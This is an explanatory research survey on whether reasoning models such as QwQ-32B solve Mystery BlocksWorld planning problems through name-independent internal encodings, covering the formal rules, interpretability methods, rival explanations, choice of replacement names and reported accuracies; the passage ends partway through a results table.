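# Do reasoning models solve renamed planning problems through name-independent internal representations?

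## BlocksWorld, its renamed versions and the claim to be tested

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. BlocksWorld, one of its standard test domains, consists of a table, a few blocks and a single hand. The task is to rearrange the blocks into the stacks that the goal describes. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 came up with a valid plan.

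Planning researchers have long used versions of such problems with the names scrambled. Drew McDermott introduced them to the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, in 1998 to check that the programs did not depend on the particular domain. Scrambled names are also useful for testing language models. A model trained on web text has processed a lot of text about picking things up and putting them down, and it might produce a correct plan from those associations without working through the rules. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, therefore includes Mystery BlocksWorld, a version of BlocksWorld in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and every other action and fact also gets an unrelated name.

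Ordinary language models mostly fail at the renamed problems, but reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, solve a fair share. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, QwQ-32B, and argued that it succeeds partly by building internal encodings of each action's role that no longer depend on the action's name. Testing that argument first requires knowing exactly what renaming changes and what it leaves the same.

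### The rules

A predicate is a fact that can be true of objects. BlocksWorld has five: a block is clear (nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it), a block is on the table, the hand is empty, the hand is holding a block, and one block is on another. A state is the list of facts true at some moment, and any fact not on the list is false. An action is a move the planner may make. Its preconditions are the facts that must be true before the move, and its effects are the facts the move makes true or false.

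The table gives the four actions as Valmeekam and colleagues wrote them in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs take as input. It also gives the names used in Mystery BlocksWorld.

| Action | Mystery name | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | attack x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty | holding x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty |
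| put down x | succumb x | holding x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | overcome x from y | holding x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | holding x; y is clear |
| unstack x from y | feast x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | holding x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty |

The hand can lift a block from the table only with "pick up" and from another block only with "unstack". "Put down" reverses "pick up", and "stack" reverses "unstack".

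The predicates change their names as well. Clear becomes "province", on the table becomes "planet", hand empty becomes "harmony", holding becomes "pain" and on becomes "craves". One complete assignment of words like this is a naming. (Anyone checking the list of namings in Kharlapenko and colleagues should know that its column headings for "holding" and "on" have changed places. Their example prompt has them the right way round.)

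### One problem in two vocabularies

In an example with three blocks, C starts on A, and A and B are on the table, so B and C are clear. The hand is empty. The goal is A on C and B on A, a tower with C at the bottom. In the Mystery version, the starting state is: province B, province C, harmony, C craves A, planet A, planet B. The goal is that A craves C and B craves A.

| Step | BlocksWorld | Mystery BlocksWorld | Situation after the move |
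|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | C in the hand; A and B on the table, both clear |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | all three on the table, all clear |
| 3 | pick up A | attack A | A in the hand; B and C on the table, both clear |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C | A on C; B on the table; A and B clear |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B | B in the hand; A on C; A clear |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A | B on A, A on C: the goal |

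No shorter plan exists, because A and B each need a lift and a stack, and C has to come off A first, which takes two more moves. The order also matters, because a planner that put B on A as soon as A was clear would satisfy half the goal but then have to take B off again to move A.

In familiar words, a reader sees at once that a block with another block on top of it can't be picked up. The word "craves" doesn't suggest that A can't be attacked once B craves A. The reader has to check the rules to find that overcoming B from A makes "province A" false and that attacking A requires "province A" to be true. Language models make mistakes when tracking conditions like these. In one Mystery problem that Valmeekam and colleagues print in full, object D craves object C, but GPT-4 starts its plan with "attack D" and wrongly lists "planet D" among the preconditions that hold. In block terms, the model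 picked up a block as if it were on the table when it was on another block.

The search space is small. Three blocks allow 22 reachable states, 13 with an empty hand and 9 with the hand holding a block, and four blocks allow 125. Renaming doesn't change these states, but it removes the help that ordinary words give in keeping track of them.

### Why the names make no difference to a planning program

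Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, give an exact sense in which two planning problems can be the same apart from their names. (STRIPS is the plain formalism of preconditions and effects used above.) A problem consists of a set of facts $F$, a set of actions $O$, an initial state $I$ and a goal $G$. An action $o$ is legal in a state $s$ if all its preconditions are in $s$, that is, if $\mathrm{pre}(o) \subseteq s$. It then leads to the state

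$$s[o] = (s \setminus \mathrm{eff}^-(o)) \cup \mathrm{eff}^+(o),$$

where $\mathrm{eff}^-(o)$ is the set of facts that the action makes false and $\mathrm{eff}^+(o)$ the set that it makes true.

A renaming consists of two one-to-one maps, $u$ for facts and $v$ for actions. The preconditions and effects of the renamed action $v(o)$ must be the renamed preconditions and effects of $o$, and $u$ must map the old initial state and goal to the new ones. Lequen and colleagues illustrate this with a Rubik's cube on which someone has consistently replaced each colour with another, which leaves the turns that solve it unchanged.

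Plans carry over under renaming. Suppose $o$ is legal in $s$. Then $s$ contains $\mathrm{pre}(o)$, so $u(s)$ contains $u(\mathrm{pre}(o))$, and $v(o)$ is legal in the renamed state. Making that move removes $u(\mathrm{eff}^-(o))$ and adds $u(\mathrm{eff}^+(o))$, which gives $u(s[o])$, the renamed version of the state that $o$ would have produced. The same holds for each move in the plan, so the final renamed state contains the renamed goal exactly when the final original state contains the original goal. Both maps are also invertible, so every legal plan in Mystery BlocksWorld is a legal plan in BlocksWorld with the names changed. The argument requires both maps to be one-to-one. If "planet" stood for both "clear" and "on the table", the two facts would merge, and stacking something on a block would also take that block off the table.

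A planning program only checks whether two symbols are the same, so Valmeekam and colleagues describe the original and renamed domains as identical for a standard planner. Renaming might change which plan a program returns if it breaks ties alphabetically, but it doesn't make any solvable problem unsolvable.

The formal problems differ only in their names, but the English prompts that language models receive also differ slightly in other ways. The ordinary BlocksWorld prompt is conversational and leaves some effects to common sense. For instance, it never states that a block is on the table after the hand puts it down. Common sense can't fill such gaps in the Mystery prompt, which spells out every precondition and effect. The Mystery prompt also contains at least one misleading preposition: "overcome A from C" means putting A *onto* C. A gap in a model's accuracy between the two prompts therefore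 need not come entirely from the names.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "attack" may become "att" and "ack". For each token, the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it through a series of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the lowest layers, it reflects little more than the token itself. In higher layers, it also reflects context, because components called attention heads copy information into it from earlier tokens, but not later ones. The model uses the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and starts again. The text a reasoning model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace. On Mystery BlocksWorld, QwQ-32B's traces are commonly more than ten thousand tokens long.

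The word "attack" therefore has a different hidden state at every layer each time it occurs. The hidden state at the five-thousandth token can contain information from the stated rule for attacking and from everything the model has since written about it. Researchers average the hidden states over many mentions of an action to get the action's encoding, which they can compare across problems.

Researchers have several ways to find out what hidden states contain and whether the model uses that information. The least invasive is probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a fact from the hidden states, such as whether block A is clear. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the rest of the model may not use it. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in models with extra training on plans, with BlocksWorld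 as an example of the task. The hidden states could separate legal from illegal moves even where the probabilities the model gave those moves did not.

The other methods interfere with the model while it runs. Patching replaces a hidden state with one saved from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum sentence but overwrites the hidden state at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved state carried the information that distinguished the two sentences. The usual measure, which *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) also uses, is how far the patch shifts the difference between the model's scores for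 the two answers.

Steering is milder than patching because it mixes a chosen vector into the hidden states and keeps part of what was there. The vector may be the difference between a model's average states under two contrasting conditions, as in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), or the encoding of an action. In ablation, the experimenter disables a component, often by setting an attention head's output to zero, and looks at what the model can no longer do.

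Any of these interventions can impair the model simply by disturbing it, so each result needs to be compared with a control, such as a random vector of the same length, the right vectors assigned to the wrong actions, or an equal number of randomly chosen heads. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one place at a time can miss effects that appear only when two places change together. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, patching both places at once made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible. So if a single patch has no effect, the model may still use the information through a combination of places.

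### The claim as three conditions

According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, the model gradually refines its encoding of each action and predicate during a trace, until the encoding reflects the role of that action or predicate in the puzzle more than the everyday meaning of its name. For testing, a name-independent encoding must meet three conditions.

1. The same action has similar encodings under different names. "Attack" in the original naming and "illuminate" in another both mean pick up, so their encodings should resemble each other.
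2. Different actions have different encodings. "Attack" should be closer to "illuminate" than to "distill", which means stack in that other naming.
3. The model uses the encoding to choose its moves.

If every action word in every naming had the same encoding, amounting to "this is a move", the encodings would match perfectly across names but be useless for planning. Distinct encodings aren't enough either, because "attack" and "feast" already differ in any model that has learned English. An encoding that is both similar across names and distinct between actions does mark an action's role, but the model might not use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if an observer can decode it but the model does not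 use it.

One way to test whether a model uses its encodings of "attack" and "succumb" is to exchange them over a long stretch of a trace. If the model chooses moves by those encodings, it should begin to treat "attack" as putting down, and so propose attacking an object when "pain" holds of it rather than when "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold. If its behavior doesn't change, that is some evidence that it wasn't using the encodings. A change in the predicted direction is much stronger evidence of use than a general drop in accuracy, which shows little because almost any disruption makes a model worse.

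All three conditions can be partly met. An encoding of "attack" can take on the role of "pick up" and still keep some of its violent meaning, and it may take on that role only in the upper layers or only late in the trace. The realistic version of the claim is that the name-independent part is large enough to help the model solve problems.

### Rival explanations

A model could solve renamed problems for other reasons, and some of those reasons would produce matching encodings along the way.

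The model may rely on **recognition**, identifying BlocksWorld behind the new names and using what it learned about BlocksWorld in training. The original names are easier to recover than they might seem. Of the five predicates, one takes no object ("harmony"), three take one and one takes two ("craves"). Two actions involve a single object and two involve a pair. That leaves only $3! \times 2! \times 2! = 24$ ways to match the names in Mystery BlocksWorld to the originals, and the preconditions rule out all but one. (Matching is harder for planning problems in general. Lequen and colleagues prove it equivalent to deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.) The example prompt in Kharlapenko and colleagues even keeps the object names "Block A" and "Block B".

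*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently identifies the original domain in its traces, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from structure alone when every symbol has been replaced. Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed QwQ-32B doing this with only one set of replacement names, which were random strings.

If models solve the renamed problems by recognizing BlocksWorld, their traces should mention the old puzzle, traces that mention it should be shorter, and the advantage should vanish in a domain that the model never met in training. But recognition should also produce similar encodings across names, because a model that has recognized BlocksWorld will treat both "attack" and "illuminate" as picking up a block. Similar encodings therefore cannot distinguish recognition from the claim. A trace that doesn't mention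 BlocksWorld is only weak evidence against recognition, because a model need not write down everything that affects its output.

In **written translation**, the model writes itself a glossary, in which "attack" is like grabbing and "succumb" is like letting go, and then plans in the familiar words. It can do this without recognising BlocksWorld. Once the glossary exists, the model relies on the text of the trace, and the hidden states at the strange words matter little. The glossary should therefore appear in the trace, and the later reasoning should use its familiar terms. Editing the glossary so that "attack" stands for letting go should change the moves to match, and deleting it should lower accuracy. Steering the encodings of "attack" or "succumb" late in the trace should have almost no effect.

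The model may have no lasting encoding of an action's role and instead look up the rule at each step. Each time it processes the action "attack", it would attend to the line of the prompt that lists what attacking requires. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* describes a simpler form of lookup in language models, in which pairs of attention heads together follow the rule "if B came after A earlier, predict B when A appears again". Retrieving a planning rule is more complicated, but the principle is the same.

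On this account, blocking attention to the rules, and to any restatement of them in the trace, should hurt the model's moves even after thousands of tokens of reasoning. A sharper test is to replace the hidden states with a vector averaged over many namings. The look-up should then fail, because the model needs the name-specific part of the hidden state to match "attack" with its earlier occurrences and find its rule. A model that relies on name-independent encodings should cope. A model can also learn both look-up and more abstract methods. Todd et al. (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained models on problems whose symbols had no fixed meaning, and found both a head that copied answers from earlier facts and mechanisms that worked on the structure of the algebra.

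The encodings may converge as a by-product, without the model using them. This idea comes from a simpler task in which a model reads a random walk over a grid of unrelated words, and its encodings of the words come to form the same grid. According to an ICLR Blogposts article, this happens because some attention heads copy information from the previous token into each token's encoding, and consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid.

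Something similar could happen in planning. Whatever the actions are called, picking up an object tends to come shortly before stacking it, and putting one down tends to come right after lifting it. Words for the same action therefore appear in similar contexts in every naming. If attention mixes information about those contexts into the hidden states, the averages will be alike for the same action and different for different ones, and the first two conditions will hold for a reason unrelated to choosing moves. This explanation predicts that replacing or removing the encodings will have no more effect than a matched control. It also predicts that a model will show the same convergence when it merely reads a successful trace it didn't produce, but the claim is compatible with that too.

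These explanations are compatible. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn et al., 2026) concluded that genuine inference of the structure and induction circuits probably run in parallel in the word-grid task. A planning model might look up rules early in a trace, rely on its encodings later, write out a glossary when it gets stuck, and recognise the old puzzle under one naming but not another. Showing that it looks up rules would therefore not be evidence against its use of encodings. A more useful test would measure how much accuracy falls when an experimenter blocks one route and leaves the others open. Even then, the drop may understate that route's contribution, because the model can fall back on another.

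## Choosing the replacement names

Any test of these explanations needs a set of new names, and the choice of names greatly affects the results. In the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues, QwQ-32B solved 5% of the puzzles when the actions had gardening names and 48% when they had names like "banish" and "entangle", even though the rules were the same. Testing only one of these sets of names would give a badly misleading estimate of the model's ability.

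### Where Mystery BlocksWorld came from

The first mystery problems were disguised logistics problems, about moving packages from place to place rather than stacking blocks. McDermott wrote a domain called Mystery for the 1998 planning competition. *AIPS Competitions*, a short history of the early contests, describes it as having "semantically useless names" for its objects and operators (actions). *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, a record kept by ICAPS, the main planning conference, lists the contest's two mystery domains as Mystery and Mprime.

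PlanBench applied the idea to BlocksWorld and offered two renamed versions. The "deceptive" version uses real words like "attack", and the "randomized" version uses random strings of letters and digits. Valmeekam and colleagues also supplied code for making more versions, so later experimenters could choose their own names.

### Kinds of replacement name

The term "deceptive" covers both misleading and unrelated names. A misleading name is a real word whose meaning conflicts with its role. One naming in Kharlapenko and colleagues' study uses "release" for pick up, "grasp" for put down, "separate" for stack and "combine" for unstack, so every action has roughly the opposite name. An unrelated name, such as "swim" for pick up, gives no help. Misleading names should cause particular mistakes, such as trying to "grasp" a block to lift it, while unrelated names should cause more scattered ones.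 Most of the words in PlanBench's deceptive version are unrelated rather than misleading.

Invented words such as "flixate" and "grample" have no dictionary meaning, but they still sound like English. "Flixate" has a verb ending, and "grample", which stands for "put down" in the study, is close to "grapple" and "trample". Random strings such as "tltezi" carry fewer associations, but a tokenizer usually splits each one into several tokens.

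A plainer option is to number everything. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) replaces predicate names with p1, p2 and so on, action names with a1, a2 and object names with o1, o2. Its language models wrote programs to solve planning problems instead of writing the plans themselves, and in several settings the programs did better without meaningful names.

The kinds of name also have no fixed order of difficulty. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems in PlanBench's deceptive version and 12 of 600 in the randomized one. But QwQ-32B did much better with random strings than with PlanBench's deceptive words, because the strings led it to recognise BlocksWorld. The comparison is imperfect because Valmeekam and colleagues gave the objects random names too.

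An experimenter also has to decide how many names to replace. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the action and predicate names in 40 BlocksWorld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model, solved 67.5, 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40.0% of the problems, respectively. The last two results differ by only one problem, but a sample of 40 is too small to rule out an effect from replacing the final quarter of the names.

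The main strength of this design is that it uses the same 40 problems at every level. A fresh sample of renamed problems might have been harder for reasons unrelated to names. Debnath and colleagues go slightly too far in attributing the whole drop to how interpretable the words are, because meaningless tokens are also less familiar than ordinary words and may be longer. Partial renaming could help further if experimenters chose which names to change. Replacing only the action names, and then only the predicate names, would show which the model relies on more.

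### Twenty namings of one puzzle

Kharlapenko and colleagues used 300 puzzles with four blocks each. They translated every puzzle into 15 namings, PlanBench's original and 14 of their own, and later added five more. QwQ-32B generated the most probable token at each step, with a limit of 24,576 tokens for the prompt and trace together. The table lists all 20 namings from hardest to easiest, with asterisks marking the later additions. With the ordinary names, the model's accuracy was 0.96.

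| Naming | Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Kind of words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | gardening | 0.05 |
| 16* | open, close, connect, disconnect | reversible operations | 0.05 |
| 18* | release, grasp, separate, combine | physical manipulation | 0.07 |
| 8 | harvest, ignite, carve, suspend | farming and crafts | 0.11 |
| 11 | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | legal proceedings | 0.14 |
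| 12 | broadcast, receive, encrypt, decode | communication technology | 0.16 |
| 7 | explore, ripen, weave, bloom | nature and growth | 0.19 |
| 5 | whisper, calculate, orbit, navigate | communication and navigation | 0.24 |
| 14 | question, resolve, interweave, liberate | philosophical inquiry | 0.24 |
| 4 | swim, fire, deduct, respond | mixed physical actions | 0.25 |
| 9 | construct, demolish, reinforce, collapse | construction and destruction | 0.25 |
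| 6 | decode, hibernate, thunder, quench | technical and elemental | 0.26 |
| 17* | chop, serve, season, taste | cooking | 0.27 |
| 20* | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | invented words | 0.29 |
| 1 | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | violence and eating | 0.33 |
| 19* | transcend, sublimate, actualize, deconstruct | abstract philosophy | 0.33 |
| 15 | summon, dismiss, fold, unravel | mystical summoning | 0.34 |
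| 2 | illuminate, silence, distill, divest | mystical and spiritual | 0.47 |
| 13 | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | dark mystical | 0.48 |
| 3 | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | random strings | 0.65 |

(The study gives 0.35 for naming 1 in another table, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

Accuracy on the first 15 namings, excluding the random strings, averages 0.25. It varies too much between namings to be explained by chance in the choice of puzzles. Even if each figure came from only 100 puzzles, the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.11 for the gardening words and from about 0.19 to 0.36 for the cooking words.

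Hard namings also leave fewer correctly solved puzzles, which were the source of the encodings used for steering. The plan was to use 40, but at an accuracy of 0.05, 300 puzzles yield only about 15.

### Do coherent words make the puzzle harder?

Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble ignoring the words' usual meanings when those meanings are related to each other. On this view, gardening and legal words are hard because they describe a coherent activity, and pairs like "open" and "close" are hard because they suggest reversible operations. Mixed or abstract words should be easier.

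They arrived at this explanation after seeing the first 15 scores, then made more namings to test it, with mixed results. "Open" and "close" came joint last, as expected, and the abstract philosophical words did fairly well. But the cooking words are as coherent as any set in the study, and at 0.27 they did slightly better than average.

The predicates make the cooking result even harder to explain by coherence. In the gardening naming, only the actions are about gardening; the predicates are "crystal", "puzzle", "vortex", "whispers" and "cipher". The legal naming is similar, with predicates such as "nebula" and "voltage". The cooking naming keeps to its theme throughout, with predicates "plated", "fresh", "kitchen", "simmering" and "marinated". If coherence were the main obstacle, the cooking naming should have been one of the hardest.

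The naming that includes "construct" and "demolish" is another poor fit. The two words are opposites from a single field, yet accuracy is the same as with "swim, fire, deduct, respond", which has no theme. The two best word sets could also count as coherent, since both have a mystical theme. The study doesn't measure coherence separately, so it is easy to call a set coherent when accuracy is low and mixed when accuracy is high.

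Another possibility is that words do harm when their usual meanings conflict with their roles. That would explain the 0.07 for "release" and "grasp". It might also explain the gardening result, because planting normally puts something into the ground and harvesting takes it out, but in this naming "plant" means pick up and "harvest" means put down. It doesn't explain naming 16, where "connect" fits stack and "disconnect" fits unstack. The predicates may be the problem there, because "paired", "matches" and "mirrors" stand for three different facts and are easy to mix up. Naming 18 has the same weakness, using "occupied" for a clear block and "crowded" for an empty hand.

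Some of the easier namings may contain accidental hints. In naming 13, which has the best score of any set of real words, a clear block is "unburdened", a block on the table is "tethered" and an empty hand is "hollow". A reader could almost guess what "unburdened" means. But naming 2 does nearly as well, and its words for the same three facts are "essence", "aura" and "nexus", so hints can't fully explain the scores either.

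The invented words are a useful comparison because they have no established meanings. If old meanings were the only obstacle, the model should do at least as well with invented words as with any set of real words, but it does better with five of the real sets. Perhaps familiar words are easier to keep track of over a long trace, or perhaps the invented words take up too many tokens. Successful traces typically run to 15,000–20,000 tokens, and names that are two tokens longer add another 2,000 over a thousand mentions. Some traces may then hit the token limit before the model reaches an answer.

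A replacement name's part of speech may matter as well. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) uses one language model to read another's failed attempts at renamed problems and comment on which names caused trouble. The instructions for the commenting model include a sample comment saying that verbs in the vocabulary get confused with actions. Kharlapenko and colleagues' names could cause this confusion, because they include verbs such as "craves" and "orbits" for some predicates.

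The 20 namings differ in coherence, fit, familiarity, length and grammar all at once, so no analysis of the existing scores can separate the effects of these properties. Running more puzzles wouldn't help much, because explaining why some namings are harder requires many namings.

A better test would keep the gardening words but change their roles, by swapping "plant" with "harvest", "nurture" with "prune", or both pairs. With the original, this makes four namings that share the same vocabulary, number of tokens and theme. If coherence lowers accuracy, all four should stay near 0.05. If the conflict between word and role lowers it, accuracy should rise when "harvest" means pick up and "plant" means put down. With 300 puzzles per naming and about 16,000 tokens per trace, the experiment would take some 19 million tokens, which is feasible for a model of this size.

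Giving the same word different roles in different namings also helps test whether the encodings are name-independent. The study already has a few such cases by accident. For example, "harvest" means pick up in naming 8 and put down in naming 10. If the encodings are name-independent, "harvest" in naming 8 should resemble "illuminate" in naming 2, which also means pick up, more than "harvest" in naming 10. Reusing a word in the same role makes the results harder to interpret. "Whisper" means pick up in both naming 5 and naming 13, so its encodings may be similar only because the word is the same.

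### How a disguise leaks

New names don't remove every clue to the original problem. The most obvious clue is the "Block A" and "Block B" left in Kharlapenko and colleagues' prompt. PlanBench's own Mystery prompt avoids this by using "object a" and "object b".

The phrasing of the actions is also the same in every naming. Stack and unstack both have the form "X from Y", as in "feast Block C from Block A", which distinguishes them from pick up and put down before the model has read any preconditions. The encodings of the words for stack and unstack might also come to resemble each other across namings partly because "from" repeatedly follows them.

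The order of the actions and facts is another clue. The Mystery prompt introduces the actions in the same order as the ordinary prompt: pick up, unstack, put down, stack. It also lists the facts of the starting state in the ordinary order, with the clear blocks first and the blocks on the table last. PlanBench's printed Mystery problems list the facts alphabetically by their new names, so their order no longer matches the ordinary one. Kharlapenko and colleagues' two printed prompts also use the same worked example with the same six-step plan, so a model that had memorized the ordinary version could match the two line by line.

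QwQ-32B may also have seen Naming 1 in training, because PlanBench published it, with example problems and plans, years before QwQ-32B's release. The model is less likely to have seen the newer namings.

Clues that appear in every naming can't explain why gardening words are so much harder than mystical ones. But they could raise accuracy under all the namings, and they make it harder to rule out that the model recognises the original domain. Removing them may not prevent recognition by stronger models, since BlocksWorld was one of the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised despite random names in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

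Anyone who reuses the 20 namings should also watch for the swapped "holding" and "on" headings in the predicate list. Like the naming with "craves", the other real-word namings among the first 15 list verbs that fit between two objects, such as "orbits" and "shrouds", under "holding", and words like "pulse" and "shadow" under "on". Copying the list as printed would produce statements like "Block C pain Block A". For the five later namings, the grammar doesn't show whether the headings are swapped, because "matches" and "mirrors" would both fit between two objects. If only the headings are wrong, the study's results are unaffected.

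### A checklist for building a set of namings

1. **Write down the predictions first.** Say which namings should be hard, and why, before running the model. Ask people who haven't seen any scores to rate how coherent each set is and how well each word fits its role.
2. **Use several namings of each kind.** Include misleading, unrelated and invented words as well as random strings or numbered symbols. One cooking set can't represent all coherent sets.
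3. **Rotate the words through the roles.** For at least some vocabularies, swap the names within each pair of opposite actions. Don't give a word the same role in two namings that will later be compared.
4. **Keep the names distinct.** Avoid near-synonyms within a naming, and avoid giving an action and a predicate the same stem.
5. **Match length and familiarity.** Count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, including the forms that appear in mid-sentence. Choose real words of similar frequency, and use the same parts of speech for the same roles.
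6. **Rename the objects.** "Object a" is the minimum. Random object names are a useful further condition, provided that the experimenter tests them separately from the other changes.
7. **Remove clues from the wording.** Write two-object actions in a neutral form, such as "overcome (A, C)", and state what each position means. Shuffle the order of the actions, rules and facts, and use a different worked example from the one in the ordinary prompt.
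8. **Give every naming the same puzzles.** Translate each answer back into the original names and check it with a plan validator. Generate the prompts, the answer checker and the published list of names from a single file, so that two columns can't change places unnoticed.
9. **Record how each attempt ends.** Count the traces that reach the token limit separately from the wrong plans. Run extra puzzles for hard namings if the encodings need a fixed number of successful traces.
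10. **Keep some namings unpublished.** Leave them out of all exploratory work and use them once, for the final test.

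## Measuring the lost accuracy and checking for recognition

An experimenter can count the puzzles that a model solves with the original names but not with the new ones. The result depends on how the experimenter checks the plans, how much the model may write and which puzzles it receives. A small loss is also ambiguous, because the model may have worked through the unfamiliar rules or may have recognized the original puzzle and solved that instead.

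### From an answer to a score

In PlanBench, a generator writes each problem in PDDL, and a translator turns it into English using a template for every action and predicate. The translator then converts the model's answer back into PDDL, and Valmeekam and colleagues run the plan through a validator. The validator starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and then checks whether the goal facts hold.

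Running the plan is fairer than comparing it with a stored solution, because most problems have several valid plans. In one of PlanBench's examples, the goal is to put an orange block on a red one, which can be done in four steps. GPT-4 took six because it needlessly moved the red block to the table first. Its plan still reaches the goal, so the validator accepts it.

Experimenters should count unreadable and missing answers separately from wrong plans, because these failures have little to do with planning. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that one of their models, Llama Nemotron, found correct answers more often than its score suggests but wrote many of them in a format that the checking code couldn't parse. OpenAI's o1-preview also didn't follow formatting instructions, so Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used a second language model to rewrite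 its plans in PDDL. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned nothing for Mystery BlocksWorld because a safety filter blocked the prompt as possibly dangerous, presumably over words like "attack" and "pain".

The usual summary of the loss is the share of accuracy kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the new names}}{\text{accuracy with the ordinary names}}$$

This share puts strong and weak models on one scale, but it depends on plan length. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time with ordinary names and 95% of the time with new ones. On six-step plans, its accuracy falls from 94% to 74%, so it keeps 78% of its accuracy. On sixteen-step plans, its accuracy falls from 85% to 44%, so it keeps only 52%. Shares from test sets with different plan lengths are therefore not comparable.

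The share also omits the pairing between the two versions of each problem. Let $b$ be the number of problems that a model solves only with the ordinary names and $c$ the number that it solves only with the new ones. The net loss is $b - c$. If the names made no difference, the net loss would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b + c}$. A net loss of 14 is strong evidence of an effect if 22 problems changed status and weak evidence if 100 did. Published totals rarely include $b$ and $c$, although they are easy to count from the raw results.

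Giving both versions of a puzzle the same token limit can exaggerate the accuracy lost to renaming. Under a limit of 24,576 tokens, QwQ-32B wrote an average of 3,633 tokens on ordinary puzzles and 16,186 on renamed (Mystery) ones, so the limit hardly matters for the ordinary puzzles but may cut off many attempts at the renamed ones. An experimenter can check this without running the model again by plotting the proportion of puzzles solved within 5,000 tokens, 10,000 tokens and so on. If the curve for the renamed puzzles is still rising at the limit, some of the lost accuracy is due to the limit.

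### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of PlanBench's problems with ordinary names, 4.3% with deceptive names and 2% with randomized names. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a prompt that made it write out the state before and after every action. Its score barely changed with ordinary names (35.6%) but roughly doubled with deceptive ones (9%). Writing out the state seems to have helped most when the names were unhelpful.

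Skill at ordinary BlocksWorld didn't carry over to the renamed version. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the non-reasoning models that Valmeekam and colleagues tested in 2024, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems without a worked example and 0.8% of the renamed ones (5 of 600).

o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed the picture. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery version and 37.3% of a new randomized version, so it kept 54% and 38% of its accuracy. Its average time per problem rose from 40 seconds to 83 and then 111.

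The random strings may not explain the whole gap between 52.8% and 37.3%. Valmeekam and colleagues made new strings in case o1-preview's training data included the published renamed version, and they also rewrote the prompt. The new prompt omits the "from" between an action's two objects and lists the stacking action first instead of the picking-up action. Both changes remove clues to the original puzzle. The lower score could therefore come from the difficulty of tracking strings like "j4gv801gnu2it0yj", from the missing clues, or from losing the benefit of anything o1-preview had memorized about the published version.

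Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview one worked example and allowed it to answer that a problem had no solution. It wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems with randomized names unsolvable, but never made this error on ordinary BlocksWorld.

Renaming also lowered accuracy outside BlocksWorld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview on 200 problems from Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. The model solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random strings in their place. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning traces, so nobody outside the company could check whether the model had recognised either domain.

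### QwQ-32B and comparable models

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran eight models on the same 300 four-block puzzles, first with ordinary names and then with PlanBench's "attack" and "feast" naming.

| Model | Ordinary | Mystery | Share kept | Mean tokens, ordinary | Mean tokens, Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 20% | 556 | 3,837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0% | 71 | 1,390 |
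| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0% | 353 | 1,479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5% | 760 | 1,142 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.81 | 0.08 | 10% | 2,387 | 8,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.66 | 0.10 | 15% | 2,674 | 10,636 |
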